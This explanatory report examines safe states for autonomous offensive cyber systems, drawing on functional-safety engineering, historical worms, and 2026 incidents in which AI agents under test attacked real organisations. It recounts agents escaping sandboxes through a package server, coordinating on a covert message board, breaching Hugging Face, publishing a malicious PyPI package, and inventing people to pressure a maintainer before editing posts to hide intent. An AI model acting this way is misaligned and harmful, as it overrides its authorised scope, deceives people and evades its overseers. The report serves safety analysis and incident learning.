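# Safe states for autonomous cyber operations: what an offensive AI system should do when control is lost

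## What is a safe state for a system that attacks computers?

An offensive cyber operation is an attempt to enter, spy on or disrupt computers that belong to somebody else. Armed forces, intelligence services and criminals run such operations, as do penetration testers, whom companies pay to break in and report the weak points. Until recently a person chose nearly every step, but AI models can now choose many of them. An autonomous cyber system is software that carries out a cyber operation in this way, without a person approving each step.

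The operators of an offensive AI system can lose the ability to direct it, as the operators of any machine can. Engineers who build railways and chemical plants plan for this by giving the machine a safe state, which is a condition it can reach and stay in after a failure, with an acceptable remaining risk of harm. A train's safe state is usually standing still, but it is much less obvious what the safe state should be for a program halfway through breaking into a company's network.

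### The parts of the system and its limits

The system is built around an AI model, which reads text and writes text, including commands. The model cannot access a network by itself. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools and permissions and keeps the logs. An agent is a model that has tools and runs in a loop, using the result of each step to choose the next. Operators send it orders and receive its reports over a command channel. A foothold is anything the system leaves on a machine it has entered, such as a program, an account or a changed setting. Some systems also leave working copies of themselves.

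These parts can fail separately. The model can stop while the footholds remain, or the command channel can fail while the model keeps working. They can also fail together. If one harness both checks permissions and writes the log, a single fault in the harness disables both safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Operators limit a system with a scope and an operating envelope. The scope covers the systems, actions and dates they have authorised. The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which the system may act at all, for instance only while the log works and somebody is on call. The idea of an envelope comes from self-driving cars, where it is called the operational design domain. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts it to agents that defend networks, and defines the envelope as a list of permitted combinations of asset type, time window, data sensitivity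 and response. For example, an agent may be allowed to disconnect a test laptop on an ordinary afternoon but not a customer-facing service during a migration.

### Automatic, supervised and autonomous operation

An automatic system applies a fixed response to a fixed trigger. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the example of MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme alleged by Edward Snowden that might strike back instantly at the source of an attack. A supervised system proposes actions for a person to approve. In the lowest of the four control states that Kang and colleagues define, for example, the agent drafts a response to an intrusion and an analyst must sign it off. An autonomous system chooses its own steps towards a goal. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*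 (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes as autonomous a September 2025 attack in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude directed intrusion tools against several networks at once with little human intervention.

The boundary between automatic and autonomous systems is not sharp. Vignard notes that automated network defences already respond too fast for anyone to watch, and asks when such a response becomes autonomous. For designing a safe state, a workable test is whether the operator could have written down the steps beforehand. The builder of an automatic system can list what it will do in the hour after its link fails, but nobody can do this for an agent that plans as it goes.

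### How capable agents are now

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well advanced AI models can attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks and defences. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

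Two models had solved Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's hardened network, by 1 December. Its builders did not plant a route in, and the agents received only an objective. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

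AISI cautioned that its staff had switched off the models' safeguards, that no person or AI was responding to alarms, and that a setup error had given the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre added that the result does not prove that a model could slip past a capable security team. These caveats are fair limits on claims about breaking into a well-defended company. They matter less for safe states, where the concern is how long an agent can keep working with nobody steering it. That is now most of a day or longer, and a link can fail, or an operator can fail to notice, in far less time.

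One assessment from earlier in 2026 is now out of date. Dotterrer and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous operations against sophisticated adversaries "will remain out of reach" until agents could sustain a realistic attack of many stages. Part of their evidence was that GPT-5.2 Codex scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of such attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol has since averaged 27% on it and GPT-6 Astra 59%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the Zero Energy runs showed the consistency that the paper found missing. However, neither of these newer models solved any challenge in the top tier of Irregular's separate test on real software and hardware.

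### What engineers mean by "safe"

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with safe states, and its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In the ILO Encyclopaedia's example, a sensor detects that a motor is running too fast, and a controller puts the machine into a safe state by cutting the power.

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 1997), the final draft of the standard, defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". EUC stands for "equipment under control", such as a motor or a chemical plant, as distinct from the electronics that run it. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk is risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A safe state therefore need not be harmless, because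 it still carries some risk that people have judged tolerable.

Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, complains that the definition doesn't say who decides whether a risk is acceptable. It could be lawmakers or the people exposed to the harm. Ladkin points out that Germans tolerate more than 5,000 road deaths a year, so by this reasoning German roads are safe, and so are every other country's, whatever their death toll. Who decides matters less on the roads, because most of the people at risk also drive, but in a cyber operation the remaining risk often falls on strangers who never agreed to it.

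The IEC standard counts only injury to people or damage to their health as harm, including injury that results from damage to property. A wiped customer database would not count, so a cyber version needs a broader definition of harm. The standard also defines a safe state as a condition of the equipment, not of its controller. In an offensive operation, the agent is in the controller's position, and the closest equivalent to the equipment is the set of machines it has entered. On that reading, a safe state depends on whether other people's computers are in an acceptable condition, so halting the agent is not enough to reach one.

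### Four familiar fallbacks

On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off. If a hose breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes go on. This is fail-safe design because the failure itself leads to the safe state, without a new decision by anyone. The drawback is that the train occasionally stops needlessly, which the IEC classes as a "safe failure" in wording reproduced in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*.

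A self-driving car that can no longer continue its trip aims for what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, normally a stop at the roadside. It has to keep sensing, steering and braking until it has parked, so it cannot switch everything off when the fault occurs. A system that keeps enough function after a fault to do this is called fail-operational.

A drone has a harder version of the same problem because it cannot stop in the air. Before take-off, its operators load a lost-link procedure, such as circling for some minutes and then flying home to land. IEC's definition allows for such cases, with a note that some safe states exist only while something continuously controls the equipment.

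When the power fails, an electric lock on a fire exit releases so that people can get out, which is called fail-safe. An electric lock on a vault stays shut to protect the valuables, which is called fail-secure. The correct responses to the same fault are opposite because the designers were protecting different things.

An agent inside someone else's network may need all three properties. It should stop acting (fail-safe) and leave no foothold that another intruder could use (fail-secure), but it may also need to keep working long enough to withdraw (fail-operational). These requirements conflict, because closing a foothold means taking further action on someone else's machine while nobody is supervising.

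It may also be impossible to make such a complicated system fail-safe. The first edition of the IEC standard (1998) left the concept out, on the grounds that it suits fairly simple systems whose ways of failing are well understood. The second edition (2010) permits fail-safe designs if they meet the standard's other requirements. An AI model is neither simple nor well understood, so a fail-safe cyber system would more plausibly get that property from a simple component around the model, such as a lease (a permission that expires unless the operator renews it).

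### Why networks are harder

Unlike a railway company, which can inspect its own trains and track, the operator of an offensive system works on machines that belong to others and often does not know what depends on them. An ordinary-looking server may run a hospital's appointments. Software can also be copied, and a stop that misses even one copy has failed. A defender who spots an intruder will try to cut the command channel, so losing it is an ordinary event, and the agent cannot easily tell a defender's action from a broken cable. Stopping also does not undo what the system has changed. Harm or exposure that continues after the stop is called a residual effect. For example, a forgotten account with a weak password can leave a machine exposed for years.

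Kang and colleagues reach a similar view from the defender's side. They give three reasons why the comparison with cars is weaker in cyber defence: harm spreads across customers and providers who share infrastructure, the agent depends on a long chain of other people's software, and opponents will attack the logs and guardrails themselves. Their framework includes a halt state in which the agent keeps only minimal authority, and a qualified operator must be able to trigger it through at least two independent channels. They tested the framework on paper against two hypothetical accidents. The design is sensible for a company defending its own network, where staff can walk to the machine if they must, but an attacker's operator may have only one channel to the agent, and that channel may itself have failed.

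### Three tests for a safe state

A proposed safe state for an autonomous cyber system has to pass three tests. The system must be able to reach it without the operator. The state must be stable, so that the system does not drift out of it, restart, or come under someone else's control. Its residual effects must be acceptable to the owners of the affected machines as well as to the operator. The older fallbacks all do fairly well on the first test but differ more on the other two.

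| Fallback | Works without the operator? | Stable afterwards? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train brakes | Yes, loss of pressure applies the brakes | For some hours, until air leaks away and crew must set handbrakes | Stranded passengers, a blocked line |
| Car pulls over | Yes, if sensing, steering and braking survive the fault | Yes | A stationary car, perhaps in a live lane |
| Drone flies home | Yes, on a route loaded beforehand | Only after landing | Risk to people under the route |
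| Fire-exit lock releases | Yes | Until power returns | An open door for thieves |
| Vault lock holds | Yes | Until power returns | Anyone inside is shut in |
| Agent halts | Only if something other than the operator triggers the halt | Only if no copy or foothold restarts it | Footholds, altered settings, damage already done |

### How operators lose control

Loss of control is a condition in which operators cannot reliably direct, limit or stop what the system does. In 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. Operators can lose control in four ways:

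- The agent works from a wrong belief about its scope, and treats a stranger's machine as one it may attack.
- The agent pursues its goal beyond a scope that it has correctly understood.
- The link fails, and the system carries on with its last orders.
- Someone else captures the system, and it takes orders from them.

Each of these defeats a different kind of stop. A cooperative stop works only if the agent recognises the situation and obeys. That may be enough for an agent with a wrong belief, if somebody notices the mistake and the order arrives. After a lost link no order arrives, so the agent has to recognise the loss and halt by itself. An agent that puts its goal first may ignore the order, and a captured one takes orders from the wrong person. An enforced stop removes network access, credentials or computing power. It needs no cooperation, but it must still take effect within the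 time budget, the interval between the fault and serious harm. It also requires the operator to control the switch, and if a copy is running on someone else's server, the server's owner controls its power and network connection.

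## What did earlier self-running programs do to networks their makers never meant to harm?

Programs have been running on strangers' computers without human control since the early internet. Most of the notorious ones were worms. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford defines a worm as a program that runs independently and can copy a fully working version of itself to other machines. A worm follows fixed instructions, so it is automatic rather than autonomous. Its author must decide before release where it may go, what it may do there and when it must stop, and usually cannot change those decisions afterwards.

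### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling on his conviction, he wanted to show how poor network security was. He designed the program to spread widely, use little computing time and avoid detection. It had no instructions to destroy anything.

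Morris designed the worm to check whether a machine was already running a copy before staying there, and to leave if it was. He also designed each copy to stop running when its machine shut down, which the court says typically happened every week or two. Together, these limits should have kept each machine to about one copy.

But Morris worried that administrators would discover the check and keep the worm out by setting their machines to report a copy that wasn't there. He therefore had the worm copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported a copy. This made the worm harder to block, but it also weakened the limit on copies that protected the machines it infected.

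The number of extra copies a one-in-seven rate produces depends on how often the check takes place. If a machine received seven repeat visits between shutdowns, it would pick up one extra copy, which its owner might never notice. Morris expected something of that order, and he was badly wrong. According to Spafford's chronology, one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7.30 a.m. On a vulnerable machine, 225 repeat visits would have left about 32 extra copies.

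Spafford, who worked from the captured program, describes the exception a little differently from the court. He says one copy in seven became "immortal" at random and never looked for other copies. He considers this the likely main cause of the overload, but he also found two faults in the ordinary check. When two copies met, the one selected to quit did much of its work before quitting. On a heavily loaded machine, copies could also fail to detect each other, and both would then run indefinitely. The check therefore became less effective as the overload grew.

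At the University of Utah, the worm raised a standard measure of how busy a machine is from below 10 to 100 within about an hour, and Princeton's main computer crashed soon after midnight. Spafford cites estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 affected machines, or 5% to 10% of the internet at the time. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report from the US Congress's auditors, found that the worm disrupted most of the country's major research centres. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, though the court put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

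Morris soon saw that the worm was multiplying far too fast, but he could not call it back because it had no working command channel. The program contained code to send a tiny message to a computer at Berkeley, possibly for monitoring, but it was faulty and never sent anything. Morris phoned a friend at Harvard, who at 3.34 a.m. posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm. They took well over 24 hours to get through, because the worm had clogged the machines and links that carried them.

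Other warnings were blocked in the same way. Spafford could not read an email about the worm that morning because the worm had overloaded his machine at Purdue, a problem he blamed on a hardware fault. Some sites had disconnected from the internet for safety, which also cut them off from the fixes. The congestion both did the harm and blocked the remedy, which made this a common-cause failure on a national scale.

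Stray copies of Morris's worm were still trying to infect machines in early December 1988. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers but not that he meant to harm them. GAO noted that a few changes to the program could have made the damage widespread. The internet avoided worse damage because Morris chose to leave out more harmful features, and the limits he built into the program did little to help.

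### Welchia, 2003

On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster, or Lovsan, began spreading among Windows computers. Another worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi, appeared a week later. Help Net Security's *New Worm Installs Security Patches* describes how Welchia removed Blaster from a machine and then tried to install Microsoft's official patch, choosing the right version for the computer's language. Welchia was programmed to uninstall itself after 1 January 2004.

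The program had a helpful purpose and a definite lifetime, but no effective limit on traffic. Every infected machine searched constantly for others, and the searching alone was enough to overwhelm networks. Cisco's *Nachi Worm Mitigation Recommendations* (2003) warned customers that routers and switches could be overloaded, and that hasty filters against the worm could block legitimate services and prevent office phones from starting up. By 20 August, two days after the worm appeared, Symantec (2003) had raised its threat rating from level two to level four. Symantec had reports of severe disruption inside large firms, and said the worm, which was supposed to clean up after Blaster, was preventing administrators from doing so.

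Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs came close to a standstill. Blaster had not infected the network, because the Navy's antivirus software already recognised it. The Navy also had Microsoft's patch and was testing it before installation, because faulty patches had caused trouble in the past. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, called Welchia's effect a sort of inadvertent denial-of-service attack, meaning one that makes a service unusable by flooding it.

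*msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (Weaver, 2003) repeats a press report that three quarters of the Navy and Marine Corps network was unusable, but Route Fifty's figures suggest it was closer to half, since the network had about 97,000 users at the time. Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the episode should be the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

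At the State Department, the defenders caused the interruption. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) describes how staff who found Welchia on the unclassified network cut the links between Washington and its embassies while they checked for damage. For nine hours, consular officers could not run background checks on visa applicants. A spokesman said there was no reason to believe that the worm had damaged the system, but staff could not know that when they cut the links, and they had no way to verify that the worm's maker meant well. Any owner who finds an unknown program on a sensitive network may reasonably respond the same way.

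Welchia also infected cash machines at two financial institutions, according to Poulsen (2003). The institutions' own monitoring detected the unusual traffic and automatically disconnected the machines, an enforced stop that the network's owners controlled.

The end date did eventually work. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to fellow network operators, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of infected machines by hand. As the rest restarted one by one after 1 January, the worm removed itself and traffic returned to normal. This is one operator's estimate, but the contrast with Blaster supports the idea that the end date helped. Blaster had none, and researchers still found it spreading from many thousands of networks a year later.

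An expiry of this kind works only if the machine's clock is right and somebody restarts the machine. The Finnish security company F-Secure made use of the reliance on the clock, advising owners to remove the worm early by setting the date forward to 2004 and restarting. The larger weakness was the choice of date, which let the worm run for four and a half months when the time budget was two days at most.

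### Stuxnet, found in 2010

Stuxnet's makers were far more careful about what it damaged. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security firm, found the program in June 2010. Stuxnet was designed to wreck centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while concealing the cause. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

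Symantec's analysts took Stuxnet apart and reported in a 2011 dossier that its destructive part ran only on a specific arrangement of industrial equipment. One of its two attack routines required certain Siemens controllers connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors. The converters had to come from one of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Few factories need to run motors that fast, and the United States controls exports of converters that can do so because they are used in uranium enrichment. On computers without the right equipment attached, Stuxnet still copied itself to other machines but left the industrial equipment alone.

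The limits on its movement were much looser. The program deleted itself from a removable drive after infecting three computers from it, and all copies were set to stop running after 24 June 2012. Even so, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines by the end of September 2010. About 60% were in Iran, which leaves some 40,000 in other countries, and most of the Iranian machines presumably had nothing to do with Natanz either.

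The cap failed partly because it applied to each drive separately. A computer could load any number of drives, so the total could keep growing past three for as long as people kept plugging drives in. The cap also did not cover copies that travelled by other routes. The expiry date was sound in principle, but it fell two years after outsiders had found the program and three years after the earliest release covered by the dossier.

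How Stuxnet spread is disputed. Each copy kept a record of the machines it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, outside the Natanz plant. This suggests that the program started among outside companies and spread in all directions, and that Natanz was one of the places it reached. That conflicts with a 2012 report by David Sanger of the *New York Times*, in which officials blamed a programming error for letting the program leave Natanz on an engineer's laptop.

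An older version suggests that the makers loosened the limits on spread deliberately. In 2013 Symantec described a predecessor that had far fewer ways of spreading and was due to stop infecting machines in July 2009. Later versions spread more aggressively. Most likely, the makers could not reliably get the narrower program into an isolated plant, so they accepted infecting more unrelated machines in exchange for a better chance of reaching it. Limiting spread directly reduces an operation's chance of success, while limiting damage does not, because sabotaging the wrong factory gains the attacker nothing.

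Stuxnet's limit on damage seems to have worked. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the program may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Nobody has publicly documented wrecked equipment anywhere else. The American oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network in 2010 and reported no ill effects. But companies such as Chevron had to find the program, work out what it did and remove it, without knowing at first that its destructive part would never run on their equipment.

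### NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya resembled ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, but paying was useless because the program kept no workable way to recover the files. It began spreading in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, the day before a national holiday, among organisations that used a popular local accounting program. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

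NotPetya started in Ukraine, but nothing kept it there, and unlike Stuxnet, it did damage wherever it could run. It spread abroad through the internal networks of the many foreign companies that had offices in Ukraine. Microsoft reported infections in 64 other countries on the first day, including Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft was a victim.

Much like the Morris worm, NotPetya checked whether it had already infected a machine. Within a day, researchers found that an administrator could create a file that made the program treat a machine as already infected and leave it alone. Morris had feared exactly this countermeasure. It protected only machines whose owners acted in time, and it had to be applied to each one separately. NotPetya had no equivalent of the single switch that an outsider had used to slow the WannaCry worm the month before.

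Its operators could probably have been more selective. The security company ESET found that their access to the accounting program gave them the official registration number of each organisation using it, so they could have distinguished a Ukrainian ministry from the local branch of a foreign shipping line, at least at the point of entry. Either they did not care about the difference or they wanted the wider damage. Some analysts read the attack as a warning to any company doing business in Ukraine. If they are right, the harm to foreign companies was deliberate. The evidence does not settle whether it was, but recklessness is enough to explain what happened.

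The usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya is $10 billion, a figure from Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, which cites a White House assessment confirmed by Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser. The company losses listed there are better documented, and include $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx and about $300 million at the shipping line Maersk, which had to reinstall some 45,000 PCs. With three other large firms, the listed losses total about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion depends on calculations that are not public. Even the lower figure would make this one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record. The victims also included a hospital group in Pennsylvania, where the harm was not only financial.

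### Limits on damage and limits on spread

In *Responsible Cyber Offense*, Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) set out how states should conduct such operations. They argue that worms need limits on spread, with "clear boundaries on where they can go", and on damage, with conditions that confine their effects to legitimate targets. They also call for a built-in kill switch, which none of these four programs had.

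| Program | Limit on damage | Limit on spread |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | No destructive code | Check for an existing copy, undone by the one-in-seven exception |
| Welchia | No destructive code; meant to repair | End date, months too late |
| Stuxnet | Strong: exact match to the target's equipment | Weak: three computers per drive, and a distant expiry date |
| NotPetya | None, apart from a check for its own earlier presence | No effective geographic limit |

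The two limits take effect at different times. Stuxnet had to be on a computer before it could examine the equipment attached to it, so its target check could not keep it off anyone's machine. A limit on spread has to work before the program copies itself, when it has much less information about where it is going. Adams and colleagues conclude that a smarter worm is almost always a safer one. That is a good argument about damage, but a worm that must enter a network to check whether it is a target will still intrude on networks that are not.

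Limiting the damage a program is designed to do does not make unlimited spread harmless. The Morris worm and Welchia were not designed to destroy anything. Nearly all the harm they did came from copying themselves and searching for new machines, or from owners' efforts to remove them. Stuxnet did less harm to bystanders, partly because it spread more quietly.

Its precision would also be hard to repeat. Natanz had a combination of machinery found almost nowhere else, and the makers evidently knew it in detail, so a program could recognise its target from a few measurements. An ordinary company network has no such signature, so a program that relies on recognising its target after arrival could easily mistake a stranger's network for it.

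## What happened when AI agents attacked real organisations during tests in 2026?

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during tests of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of several outside organisations. An agent at AISI tried to get malicious code into a public software project. All of these agents had left their assigned exercises to look for solutions elsewhere.

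These incidents are well-documented cases of capable agents attacking networks that nobody had told them to attack, though none was part of an offensive operation. The testers had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in released models, as is common when measuring what a model can do. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to everyday use of the same models, but a better guide to offensive systems, whose operators would also need those filters off.

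| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to July 2026 | From January 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| Internet access | Blocked, apart from a shared package server | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Most serious result | Control of part of Hugging Face's production systems | Entry to company databases | Malicious code, which a maintainer refused |
| First to notice the outside attack | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in old transcripts | AISI's security monitoring |

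### Three kinds of boundary

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a given program. OpenAI relied on a technical barrier to contain the agents, running each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct route to the internet. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let the sandboxes contact one internal server that fetched approved packages from outside.

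That server could reach the internet, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it that let them send their own requests through it. Many sandboxes also shared a single login to the server, so agents that should have been working alone could leave files there for each other. This was a common-cause failure, because one shared service broke the agents' isolation from both the internet and each other. OpenAI had added the server partly to reduce direct contact with the outside.

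In Anthropic's tests, the barrier existed only in the instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a fictional company's machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that built the exercises. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

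AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but nothing restricted what they did to anyone outside the institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. The law firm Pinsent Masons, summarising the institute's technical report, notes that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed to be told this.

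AISI's sandbox worked as designed, but the agents still targeted organisations outside the test. An operating envelope for an offensive system must protect everyone else as well as the tester, whom the sandbox did protect.

### What the agents reached

OpenAI's incident began on 12 May, when an agent that was missing a file during a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet. On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over it, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

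An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents stuck on their tasks inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took full control of at least one production machine and gained administrator access to a cluster of others. They copied production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. One agent changed a private repository and proposed merging the change, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

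The agents used other people's systems to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account on another service that OpenAI did not name. According to the technical report, the agents launched attacks from the Modal customer's application and kept stolen credentials and tools in the other account. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The owners of the application and the account had no connection with OpenAI's test.

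Anthropic's incidents were smaller, and the models used only basic methods. In July the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. In the incident Anthropic considered most damaging, the exercise's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked it instead. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data.

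Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. In its written reasoning, the model treated the registry as part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security checks removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. One belonged to a security company, whose scanner leaked credentials when it installed the package to check it for malware. The model then used those credentials to enter more of the company's systems.

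In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its assigned target because the test environment had shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which raised the total to four incidents in seven runs. The additional incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the run, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed the settings to make access easier and read one person's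 personal information.

The same study suggested that the first incident was worse than it had appeared. Anthropic found that in the most aggressive of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model had downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted an account. The PyPI incident now seems slightly less serious, because Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies examining new packages in isolation. The model had no control over who installed the package, so this was luck.

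AISI compared two cyber ranges using seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, although it accounted for only 43 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the total can be misleading.

That agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent files directly to real people. A member of the public became suspicious of one file and opened it in an isolated environment. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found the messages and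 reused that agent's accounts.

AISI has found no real-world harm from these incidents, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being vigilant. The result could have been different if the maintainer had had less time or the invented colleagues had been more persuasive. The operator played no part in the maintainer's refusal and did not yet know about the request.

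### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

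OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. The most likely explanation is that a hacking test sets off hacking alarms even when it is going well, so such an alert is easy to dismiss unless somebody has decided beforehand which ones end the run. By then agents had held administrator rights over the server since the previous day, and the intrusion into Hugging Face came two weeks later.

Stopping that one run might not have prevented the intrusion. After OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the server on 5 July, agents found another way out within days. Ending the run would have helped only if OpenAI had also kept the tests off until it understood what the agents were doing, and it still lacked that understanding in July. Responders on 5 July found clear evidence that someone had taken over the server, and they repaired it as a security fault. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about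 the message board or what the agents' communication meant, although the 27 June responders had already identified it.

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion into its systems, and disclosed it on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it did not know which model. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

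OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion by accident. On 19 July its monitoring detected agents attacking its own research infrastructure in a separate incident. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in the outside account. They passed these on to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, about a week after the main intrusion. For most of that week, Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it but did not know which operator to contact.

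No alarm alerted Anthropic to its incidents. The company started looking on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement, stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified the first three incidents the next day. The earliest of these dated from April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. It was able to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

The search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to warrant further review, and found no further cases as severe. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly each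 organisation has searched. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) reported at the end of August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

AISI's case was detected the fastest, though its agents had been active on the open internet since 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general network security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran.

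AISI began its runs four days after OpenAI publicly admitted that agents under test had attacked another company. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### What the organisations changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut its research sandboxes off from the package server. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model responsible, and it moved the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into restricted storage. It is now putting two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk tests, so that compromising one service should no longer be enough to reach outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company paused one stage of training on the models it was preparing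 for release. In late August its largest planned such run was still on hold.

OpenAI has also extended the automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, but the alert of 27 June gave two weeks' notice. OpenAI appears to accept this point, since it is also rewriting the rules on who must halt a test and when.

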